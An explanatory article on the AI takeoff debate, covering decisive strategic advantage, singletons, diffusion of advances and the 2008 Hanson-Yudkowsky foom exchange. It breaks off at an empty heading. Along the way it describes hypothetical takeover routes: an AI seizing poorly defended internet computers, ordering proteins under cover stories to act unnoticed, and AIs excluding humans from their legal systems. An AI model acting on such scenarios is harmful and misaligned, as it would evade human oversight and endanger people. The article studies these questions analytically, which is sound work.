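# Decisive strategic advantage versus diffusion in debates about AI takeoff

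## What the dispute is about

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Writers who expect a takeoff disagree about who would hold power at the end of it. Some think one project (a company, a government programme or a single AI system) could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Others think the leader's gains would spread to rivals through trade, imitation and leaks quickly enough for several of them to stay close behind. The answer affects whether a government should prepare to inspect one runaway laboratory or to manage competition among a dozen strong ones.

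### The intelligence explosion

Both camps build on an argument that the British mathematician Irving John Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI improves the process that produces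 better AI.

The argument that machines designing better machines would lead to an "explosion" needs an extra premise about how hard each further improvement is. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes a year to design its successor. If each later machine takes half as long as the one before, new designs arrive after 1 year, 1.5 years, 1.75 years and so on, and an unlimited number fit inside two years, until some physical limit stops the series. If each machine instead takes 20% longer than the one before because improvements get harder to find, the waits grow to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 years, and the machines keep improving indefinitely without an explosion.

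Good also left open what machines everyone else would have when the first ultraintelligent machine started work. The intelligence explosion would have very different political results if others had machines nearly as capable than if they had nothing comparable.

### How fast, and where

People debating takeoff often conflate how fast the growth is with whether it happens in one place. A fast or "hard" takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow or "soft" one lasts years or longer, though definitions vary and some writers reserve "fast" for minutes to days. A local takeoff, nicknamed "foom", happens inside one project or one AI while the rest of the world stays far behind. In a global takeoff, many projects advance together, each building on the others' progress.

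Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), for example, treats the speed of takeoff and whether one actor gains control as a single question. In its account, a fast takeoff gives complete control to the one actor with the first such AI, while a slow takeoff leaves the outcome to the usual competition among many actors. This pairing is natural but not necessary, and the people who began the modern debate did not accept it.

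Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, debated AI takeoff on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson rejected a local takeoff, but in a comment under Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement* he wrote that he expected an economy run on machine intelligence to double in a week to a month. Astral Codex Ten puts the world economy's current doubling time at about 25 years. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and thought it would probably be quick, but he wrote the same month that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson's worldwide takeoff could easily be faster than that two-year version of Yudkowsky's local one.

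Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Even when they argued about a number of years, they were disagreeing about secrecy. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson told the audience that the key question was "how local that rate of change might start", and that they did not disagree about the eventual rate. Yudkowsky also separated the two questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which begins from Good's paper and discusses local versus distributed explosions in its own section.

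Takeoff speed affects whether capability is concentrated in one place, which is probably why people merge the two questions. Suppose a leader's ability doubles at a steady pace and its nearest rival reaches every point six months later. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. If the lag then shrinks to two weeks, perhaps because the rival has AI researchers of its own to help it copy, the ratio drops back to about 1.4. The gap depends on how many doublings fit inside the lag. A faster takeoff shortens the doubling time, but it may also shorten the lag, and speed alone doesn't determine by how much.

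The term "slow takeoff" is also confusing and, on its own, tells readers rather little about what an author expects, because many writers use "slow" to mean "smooth", that is, without a sudden jump. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time, since AI would help build better AI throughout, not only near the end. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of "slow" takeoff in this sense, considers an intelligence explosion very likely, according to the notes to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that scores each author's scenario separately on whether there is an explosion, a sudden jump or a dominant project.

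### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Whether a 64-to-1 gap is overwhelming depends on what the leader could do with it. The debate's usual term for an overwhelming lead, decisive strategic advantage (DSA), comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a project has a DSA when its "technological and other advantages" are great enough to let it take complete control of the world. Sotala quotes this definition in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*.

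A company with a model that no competitor can match does not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because domination means prevailing over everyone else together, including armies and governments that build no AI. The phrase "and other advantages" in the definition covers money, factories and computing hardware, so the advantage need not come entirely from AI ability. A DSA is the ability to dominate, which its holder might never use.

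A DSA is also distinct from a fast takeoff, which Sotala argues would be enough to give an AI a DSA but is not required for one. In a fast takeoff, the AI becomes so superior in every respect that people can take its advantage for granted. Without one, an AI could still win if its skill in one form of attack exceeded the world's defence against that attack and it had enough manufacturing ability to keep itself running afterwards. The superiority needed for a DSA therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence as well as on the size of the lead. Sotala shows that a DSA without a fast takeoff is conceivable but does not estimate how likely it is.

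A DSA might lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify, as would a shared moral code if enough people enforced it on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

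A singleton can arise without a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), for instance by broad agreement, and the holder of a DSA might decline to form one. But Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI could plausibly produce a singleton, because the agency that held it could stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies its security depended on. His argument is about diffusion as much as power, since the leader makes its lead permanent by blocking the ways rivals would learn.

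Whether a singleton would be good is a separate question, and Bostrom gave reasons on both sides. It could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves, but if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, whereas a badly run state today loses people to its neighbours, picks up their science and technology, and may be overtaken by them. A world of many AIs would not guarantee human safety either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he feared even a foom spread across many AIs, since they would have no trouble agreeing to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson expected AIs to respect existing law for fear of losing its protection themselves.

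### How an advance spreads

Diffusion is the spread of an advance from its originator to others by any route. Leakage is diffusion that the originator did not choose.

| Route | What the rival gets | Does the originator choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Use of the finished system, for a fee | Yes |
| Publication | The method, or the whole model if the originator releases its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) | Yes |
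| Staff moves | Know-how that employees carry to a new employer | No |
| Copying of products | An imitation, which the rival makes by taking the product apart or by training its own model on the product's outputs | No |
| Spying | Knowledge of plans, methods and results | No |
| Theft | The thing itself, such as the file that holds a model's parameters | No |
| Independent rediscovery | The same advance, by its own work | No |

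Independent rediscovery is hard to classify because it ends a lead as surely as leakage does, although nothing passes from the originator to the rival. Even a perfectly sealed laboratory has no protection against it.

An originator that wants to keep its lead can hoard its advances, which means keeping them private instead of publishing or selling them. Hoarding makes copying harder, since rivals cannot imitate a product they cannot buy or use, but it does less to prevent leaks through staff moves, spying and theft. The originator also loses the income from sales, some of which would have paid for more research.

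Chosen and unchosen spread are harder to separate in practice than in the table. In the 2011 debate, Hanson gave the example of a software company that sets up in Silicon Valley. Its official policy may be secrecy, but it knows that employees will come and go and take secrets with them, and it accepts this because it gains other firms' secrets the same way. Sending staff to conferences is a similar trade. Yudkowsky replied that this was a side effect, "a lesser form of publication", and that he knew of no group of firms that deliberately traded innovations among its members while shutting out everyone else. He also told the audience, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs.

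Ideas can leak more in one direction than the other, so a project that uses everyone's published work while publishing nothing could gain on the field without being any better at research. Hanson replied that secrecy also has disadvantages. He thought that outside a war, or without a strong and immediate military use, a group usually gains more by adding its technology to the pool that the whole world develops together. Neither man offered measurements, and in 2011 there was little about AI to measure.

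### The two positions

For decades the dispute was about hypothetical machines. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers began using their own models for AI research, so a company's private advance could help it find the next one faster. How long such an advance stays private therefore became a practical question.

Those who think one project could win a DSA start from the loop that Good described. A project whose AI is better at AI research can use it to improve that AI further. If each gain is large, or if gains come faster than rivals can learn of them, the lead widens. The project can keep its best system for its own use and sell weaker versions or nothing at all, so outsiders may not know how far behind they are. In Yudkowsky's version of the view, which he restated in 2011, somebody builds the first prototype that really works and it improves from there, without a large industry advancing alongside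 it. Other writers argue that a modest lead could become decisive even if progress is gradual throughout. On either account, by the time a rival reaches the leader's earlier position, the leader may be too far ahead to catch.

Those who expect diffusion think useful advances are mostly small, numerous and scattered across many organisations. Any one project then does only a small part of the world's research and depends on others for ideas, tools, customers and staff. Its rivals can buy much of what it sells, hire some of the people it trained, copy what they can see and rediscover much of the rest. They can also use AI in their own research, so AI speeds up followers as well as the leader. Hanson added in 2011 that being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage, because competitors differ along many dimensions and it is hard to be better at all of them. On this view, growth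 could still be explosive, with the world economy doubling in weeks, while the lead passes between projects several times.

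## The 2008 debate on whether one project could outgrow the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and comments from their 2008 exchange, most of them from November and December. Early on, Hanson wrote that they agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

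### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an economist's version of Good's loop. Companies use tools to make better tools. If tool A helps people improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A, all three can improve together, fastest when the loop is short and each link is strong. Most such bursts of improvement end quickly. Hanson thought no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

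Hanson then asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reviewing a plan from a fictional firm, UberTool Corp. The firm has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another and will spend millions on a burst of this mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and work on whatever makes its own toolmakers more productive. It will expand and "take over the world" only once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny probability of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what could convince anyone that the firm had even that tiny probability.

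Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that even farming was too low a standard. He said he would also distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not talk like that.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for "augmenting human intellect". In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He understood before almost anyone that computer tools offer unusually tight loops of self-improvement, he knew a lot about what they would look like, and he had a skilled team working on them for years. He never suggested that the team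 might take over the world, and it came nowhere near it. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few ideas. He thought that even traveling forward in time to see a modern demonstration would not have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If he is right, UberTool's secrecy hurts the firm by cutting it off from the people who would find most of the improvements.

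Engelbart is only one case, and Hanson's claim was narrow. He granted that small teams had sometimes gained disproportionate power, but he could not recall one that had done so with rapidly improving tools. In the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, one reader offered the atomic bombs of August 1945 as a counterexample, and another replied that the United States was not a small team. Military coups also came up in the thread, but they do not involve improving tools.

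Yudkowsky explained the failure differently, arguing that the mouse did too little to help people build better computers. He generously estimated that Engelbart's computers gave a 10% gain on some kinds of problem, and said they didn't help at all with much of the work of improving computers. He thought things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked whether he really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky replied that office work was beside the point, because he cared about the part of the gain that goes into making better tools, which then help make even better ones.

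### Three jumps in growth

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. He argued that steady growth had a few times given way, with little warning, to much faster growth. These jumps came with humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, and he sometimes included animal brains, about 600 million years ago. He judged the jumps for humans, farming and industry to be about equally large, measured by the change in growth rate, and estimated that farming increased the rate by a factor of about a hundred.

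He inferred from the timing of these jumps that another was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue within a century. He expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month, growing roughly 300 to 1,300 times faster than today.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its cause would change. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the computing power on a chip. Human engineers produce those doublings, and they have always thought at the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he would be "downright indignant" if progress did not speed up, though he would not predict by how much. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs worth five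 IQ points each. Hanson replied that his estimate averaged over all the candidates, and that he had never claimed they would have the same effect.

Hanson relied on the series only cautiously because it had just three or four data points, and he put the chance that it would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. He had more trust in the kind of reasoning behind it, because thousands of researchers had spent decades checking the concepts of growth economics against data, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts for himself.

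### An optimizer that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's central concept was optimization, which he described as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. An engineer can design a car that travels, but putting its parts together at random would almost never produce one, because very few arrangements work. Natural selection also finds rare arrangements that work, such as animals, but without a mind.

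He then separated the products of this search (the object level) from the process that does the searching (the meta level). In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. In human history, bridges and theories of gravity are on the object level, while the brain does the searching. He argued that nearly all progress so far had happened on the object level. Yudkowsky called the searching process "protected", meaning that it runs in the background and its products, such as a better wolf or a better bridge, do not rewrite it. Progress could still accelerate, because each discovery opens the way to others. He compared this to someone jumping between islands where good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the jumper reaches better and better islands with the same pair of legs.

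Occasionally, something produced by a search process changed the process itself. Sex added the shuffling of genes to natural selection, and writing and science changed how people used their brains. Yudkowsky thought that changes like these separated the epochs of history. But science has never rewired a brain, and inventing Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence) did not make its inventor a perfect reasoner.

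An AI that understood its own program could change any part of it. Suppose someone gives it the seemingly ordinary programming problem of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old method, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. If that problem is how to search for better programs, solving it also makes the AI better at finding improvements.

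Hanson tried to test against the past the idea that changes to the search matter most. If it were true, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. The record did not fit well. Of five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two were changes to the search. Writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson attributed the industrial revolution instead to networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support.

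Yudkowsky had not meant to make such predictions. He was interested in how fast a search produces new designs, which counts of people or goods measure badly. For example, if wolves evolved to use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better, their numbers might even fall. He saw farming as the start of a cascade: surplus crops led to cities, and cities led to specialists and writing. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but, as Hanson pointed out, it weakens the history as evidence for Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson asked why a future change to the search should be expected to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups did not come from such changes. He added that an AI might be able to rewrite itself without having the wisdom to do it usefully.

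### Flat or foom

Yudkowsky answered that rewriting oneself changes the shape of the growth curve, and he explained this with bonds. Someone who spends the interest on a bond collects the same amount every year, so total earnings grow in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns more as the total grows, so dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve of compound interest. In general, he replaced a curve y = f(t), where progress depends on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on the progress already made.

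He tried the same step on Moore's Law. Suppose chips double in speed after every 18 months of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest chips. After 18 months they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months. The waits keep halving, as in the explosive version of Good's loop, so all the doublings happen within three years. The solution to his equation, dy/dt = e^y, reaches infinity at a finite date. He did not believe this literally, because physics sets limits and the example leaves out smarter minds, which he considered the interesting part. But even a long delay for such researchers would be short for everyone else. If they ran 64 times faster than people, a problem that held them up for ten of their years would take about eight weeks in the outside world.

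A program that rewrites itself can also stop improving. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Yudkowsky supposed that this made the compiler 20% faster, and that the extra speed then let it find a few more improvements. The total gain would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and never pass 25%. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, solved problems with rules of thumb that it could modify, including its rules for modifying rules. It won a tournament of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and it stalled even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the general knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

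Eliezer Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate the boundary between AI self-improvement that stalls and self-improvement that takes off. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly withdrew a control rod from a pile of uranium and graphite. The radiation rose and levelled off after each earlier pull, but after the last one it kept rising. The factor k had reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, increasing about 16,000-fold. At k = 0.9994, each fission would have led to only about 1,700 others on average before its chain died out.

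For an AI, k is roughly the number of further improvements that an average improvement makes possible. The compiler in Yudkowsky's example has a k of 0.2, because each gain produces a further gain a fifth as large. An AI's designers could raise k a little at a time and see almost nothing happen until it passed 1, when each improvement would lead to more than one other on average. Yudkowsky warned that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction was loose, since neutrons do the same thing every time while an AI has to invent something new.

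Growth continues when k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 rounds. That took two minutes in Fermi's pile, and Yudkowsky noted that it can take a tenth of a second in a sphere of plutonium that is already "prompt critical". If an AI needed a week for each round of improvements, it would take 22 years. So to outgrow everyone else, a project that crosses the threshold also needs short rounds or a k well above 1.

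Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed AI might think far faster than a person, because computer chips of the time ran through about 2 billion steps a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. An AI could also suddenly gain a lot of hardware by renting computers or taking over badly defended ones on the internet. Human ancestors needed about five million years to grow brains five times larger, but an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the largest jump when an AI became able to do AI theory itself.

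Yudkowsky also argued that better minds do not get steadily harder to find. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He thought that if blind evolution hit no barrier on the way to human intelligence, an intelligent designer probably would not hit one there either. Hanson considered the factor of four "far from sufficient" to show this, and asked whether anyone had published such a result. Yudkowsky did not know of anyone who had looked.

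Putting these pieces together, he concluded that an AI working on itself would either stall or shoot upwards, and that a gradual rise would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". His own equations give this less support than he suggested. Take dy/dt = y^a, where y is the level of ability, starting at 1, and a is how strongly ability speeds up its own growth:

| a | Ability at time 1 | at time 5 | at time 9 | at time 10 |
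|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,100 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

Growth neither stalls nor explodes for any value of a between 0 and 1, a wider range than the word "keyhole" suggests. Yudkowsky could reply that the table's unit of time might be a second or a century, and that on most possible timescales the growth would look either frozen or instantaneous to a human observer. That is a fair reply, but it depends on a guess about how long the rounds take, and he had no measurements of that. He said explicitly that he did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

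He did name some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, people push an AI up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings well enough to take off.

### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky remarked that his claim was not so radical, since it only meant that AI would miss the narrow range of speeds that people experience as gradual. Hanson replied with a parody in which a start-up's founders study many models of demand for their product and find that nearly all fall into two groups. In the slow group, investors lose most of their million dollars, and in the fast group they soon make billions. The founders conclude that even a 0.1% chance of the fast group makes the firm a great investment. Investors call this a "hockey-stick" forecast, after the shape of the curve, and distrust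 it because very few million-dollar investments return billions. In the same way, explosive growth could occur in half of the models that someone can imagine and still almost never happen.

Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. But he said that because Microsoft and Google exist, no universal law can prevent such growth, and that much of what slows companies down (bad incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation, taxes) would not slow a single mind. Hanson answered that the easiest improvements get used up first in any field, including when a mind improves its own program. He allowed that some things might explode, but said that finding a model in which something explodes is little evidence that it will. Yudkowsky showed that a takeoff was possible, which Hanson had not denied. To estimate how likely it was, Yudkowsky needed evidence about AI in particular,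 and his evidence was mostly about brains.

Hanson also kept asking for the core argument in one piece. When none came, he wrote a version himself, in which a machine can rewrite all of itself and so improves faster than a brain can, its growth speeds up as it gets smarter, and whatever grows fastest eventually wins. Yudkowsky replied with his flat-or-foom claim and promised to explain it in a full post. Later Hanson suggested pausing until Yudkowsky felt ready to make his key argument. Yudkowsky said that he preferred to go through the subject systematically and settle each disagreement on the way, because starting from the conclusion encourages people to rationalise. He also had several separate reasons for expecting a sudden rise, any of which might be enough, and he said that staking everything on one would only make the story sound simpler. Hanson was not satisfied. His post *What Core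 Argument?* comes first in the concluding group in LessWrong Wiki's index to the debate, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson held that people should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked which well-tested concept could tell him how Moore's Law would have gone if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in real time from 1970. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper on economic growth with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky read it and found that in its model machine workers became cheaper over time but never faster than people. Hanson explained that standard models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. That simplification is sensible for human workers, whose speed hardly varies, but Yudkowsky was asking specifically about speed.

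Hanson still doubted that growth could span so many orders of magnitude. Nations and species can have very complicated dynamics, he wrote, but few ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. Yet Yudkowsky seemed to want a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail, and that could use them to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already general-purpose factories that can copy themselves, and that an AI somewhat smarter than people could easily invent cover stories for its orders. He thus explained how a very capable AI might act unnoticed, but not how the box became so capable in a week.

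Yudkowsky granted that a millionfold rise over two years would be enough for his argument. That requires a doubling about every five weeks, whereas a thousandfold rise in a week requires one every 17 hours. Hanson forecast growth at least as fast as the two-year case for the whole economy, so he could hardly call it absurd for one project. His objection had to be that the project would not be growing alone. He expected the next jump to be worldwide, as farming and industry were, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

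## The 2008 debate on whether improvements would spread

Hanson's forecast of a worldwide jump depended on how easily competitors could learn from one another. He had already listed factors that affect this in *Friendliness Factors*, one of the earliest posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next version of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and to consider how much better the best firm would be than the second best, the average or the worst. The larger the gaps, the more each firm should worry that this round will be its last. The list grew to fifteen entries as Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions from the comments.

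| Factor | What it means | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Competitors have unequal resources | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins help a competitor win again | Widens it |
| Grab it first | Something valuable costs little to seize and defend | Widens it |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results | Widens it |
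| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, not on many small ones | Widens it |
| Legal barriers | Laws stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
| Interdependence | Firms buy inputs from one another, so suppliers share in the winner's gains | Narrows it |
| Information leaks | Competitors learn what the best firm is doing and copy it | Narrows it |
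| Shared standards | Competitors use common designs, so they can understand and use what leaks | Narrows it |
| Anti-trust | Society stops a few competitors from winning too much | Narrows it |
| Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to its own niche | Lets more of them survive |
| Competitor count | More firms take part | Narrows the lead over the runner-up, widens it over the average |
| Sharing deals | Firms own stakes in one another or have common values | Either way: they mind losing less, but they also share more information |
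| Quality sensitivity | Buyers respond strongly or weakly to quality | Either way |
| Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Success can part company with quality |

Lumpy design and information leaks mattered most in the rest of the debate, and a simple example shows how they interact. Suppose ten firms each make 100 small design choices, get each one right half the time, and score a point for every right choice. The best firm will typically score about 58 and the runner-up about 55. Now suppose two average firms, with 50 right choices each, can see and copy what works in each other's products. Each got right about half of what the other got wrong, so both end up near 75, well ahead of the best firm working alone. If design is instead lumpy, so that quality depends on one crucial choice that a firm has a one-in-ten chance of getting right, the most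 likely result is that exactly one firm has a working product. Two firms that both missed that choice gain nothing by copying each other.

This example assumes that a firm can recognise a good choice and that a part from one product fits into another. Yudkowsky later denied that the second assumption holds for AI programs.

Hanson thought the gap between winners and losers had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry, two of the past transitions in his post *Outside View of Singularity*, produced much smaller gaps. He attributed the difference mainly to information "becoming much leakier", partly because of shared standards, and took it as a good sign for the future.

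Hanson gave no measurements, and the same cases can be read less hopefully. Farming and industry both spread among people, who have the same kind of brain and can learn one another's languages. The difference between these cases and the origin of life may therefore be a single step, from competitors that could not learn from each other to competitors that could. In that case, the history supports Hanson only if AI projects can learn from one another about as easily as human societies did.

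Yudkowsky agreed with every factor Hanson had listed and added others. One was "structure variance", the idea that the more competitors' designs differ, the more their results differ, which might also undo the benefit of shared standards. Another was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its own structure. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

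Yudkowsky also thought competitors share more when they have the same values and expect smooth rewards, and less when they think they are racing for a "Holy Grail". He therefore considered Engelbart more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate. He pointed out that many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, so a leak would not give competitors access to those computers.

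### Whether a project can be self-sufficient

On 27 November Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought that people who expect large changes tend to imagine far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that supply nearly all their own mass and energy, although a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and almost nobody wants to build one. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), imagined factories that did everything inside a single device, including quality control, waste management and error correction. Hanson suspected that such visions come from our past in small tribes that met most of their own needs. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but said that small groups that trade are too, and remain far more capable.

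He thought a local takeoff required the same kind of independence. Progress in the crucial technology would have to depend only on advances within that technology, a small group would have to be able to keep producing those advances at will, and the advances alone would have to be enough for the group to take over the world. He argued that in the existing economy, advances in each part of the world depend on advances everywhere else. A critic could agree that this describes today's economy but question whether it would hold for a project whose researchers are programs, since such a project could produce much more of what it needs.

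Yudkowsky answered that automating one more step of a process helps only a little if people must still carry out others. The main gain comes when no step needs a person and the process can run at full speed. He argued that anything that has to happen a trillion times must be automatic, as it is inside a computer chip. He expected nanotechnology to become more like the inside of a chip than the inside of a factory, and guessed that this would happen gradually.

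Hanson agreed about the gradual part, but said that automated production need not be local, since different groups might each automate a different stage and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers could cheaply send hard calculations to distant specialised machines but mostly did not, though he added that this proved nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to current conditions, which might change in either direction. Both argued by analogy, and neither had an example of an AI project that could have settled the question.

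### Why gains might stay where they are made

Yudkowsky set out his main case against diffusion on 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He began by describing the future he thought Hanson considered most likely, warning that he might have misunderstood Hanson's view. In that future, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills widely. Collectively they might be more competent than any person, but no single one is. The whole economy speeds up together, and the benefits go to trading partners, suppliers and existing companies.

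He doubted that the specialised AIs could exist. He argued that a human ability comes from many parts of the brain passing information to one another, so getting humanlike performance in only one field would be like having a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. Although a program could beat people at chess in its own inhuman way, he did not expect one to do biology research at a human level unless it could also learn many other jobs. This is a stronger objection to the idea of specialised AIs than to diffusion, since general AIs might also trade with one another.

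He also argued that AIs would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", by which he meant what a mind has learned, as opposed to the raw data it learned from. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further thoughts on it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Even if they run the same program, they need a special language for sharing what they know, and if their designs differ, translation becomes far harder. He pointed out that in 2008 a programmer could download a database of chess games or other examples, but nobody sold ready-made learned content that would plug into any new system. He thought it was easier to let each program do the learning again, and that cheaper computing would make this easier still.

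The same barrier applied to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. Yudkowsky allowed that abstract insights, such as a better general method for some common subtask, might be worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand the method, what it is for and how to build it into its own design. An AI that could do that could do AI theory, and he expected such an AI to be taking off already. So by the time AIs were sophisticated enough to trade improvements, the takeoff would have begun. The "compound interest" on each AI's improvements would therefore stay with that AI.

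Yudkowsky's argument depends on two stated premises and one unstated one. He assumed that AI projects would have very different designs, as the projects he saw at conferences did, and that AIs could not translate improvements between designs before they could take off. He granted exceptions for AIs that people deliberately build on one design so that they can share improvements, and for superintelligences in the long run. He also assumed, without saying so, that people would not do the translating. Human researchers can read about a method that works in one program and rebuild it in another, even if neither program could. Yudkowsky answered this partly by noting that only a few algorithms were ever widely adopted. To answer it fully, he has to argue that human translators would be too slow once an AI was improving itself, so his case that takeoff would be local depends on his case that it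 would be fast.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared everything with each other, people would be left behind. An improvement to an AI's program would be no use to a biological brain, which nobody designed to accept upgrades, and he thought it would be hardly more use to a brain copied into a computer. People would be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. Economists usually expect even the least productive worker to find something worth trading, but he noted that this assumes the worker is easy to train, check and trust. Fast AIs would not spend what felt to them like a year explaining an idea to a person in return for a slow and probably wrong answer.

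### Standards and the human heritage

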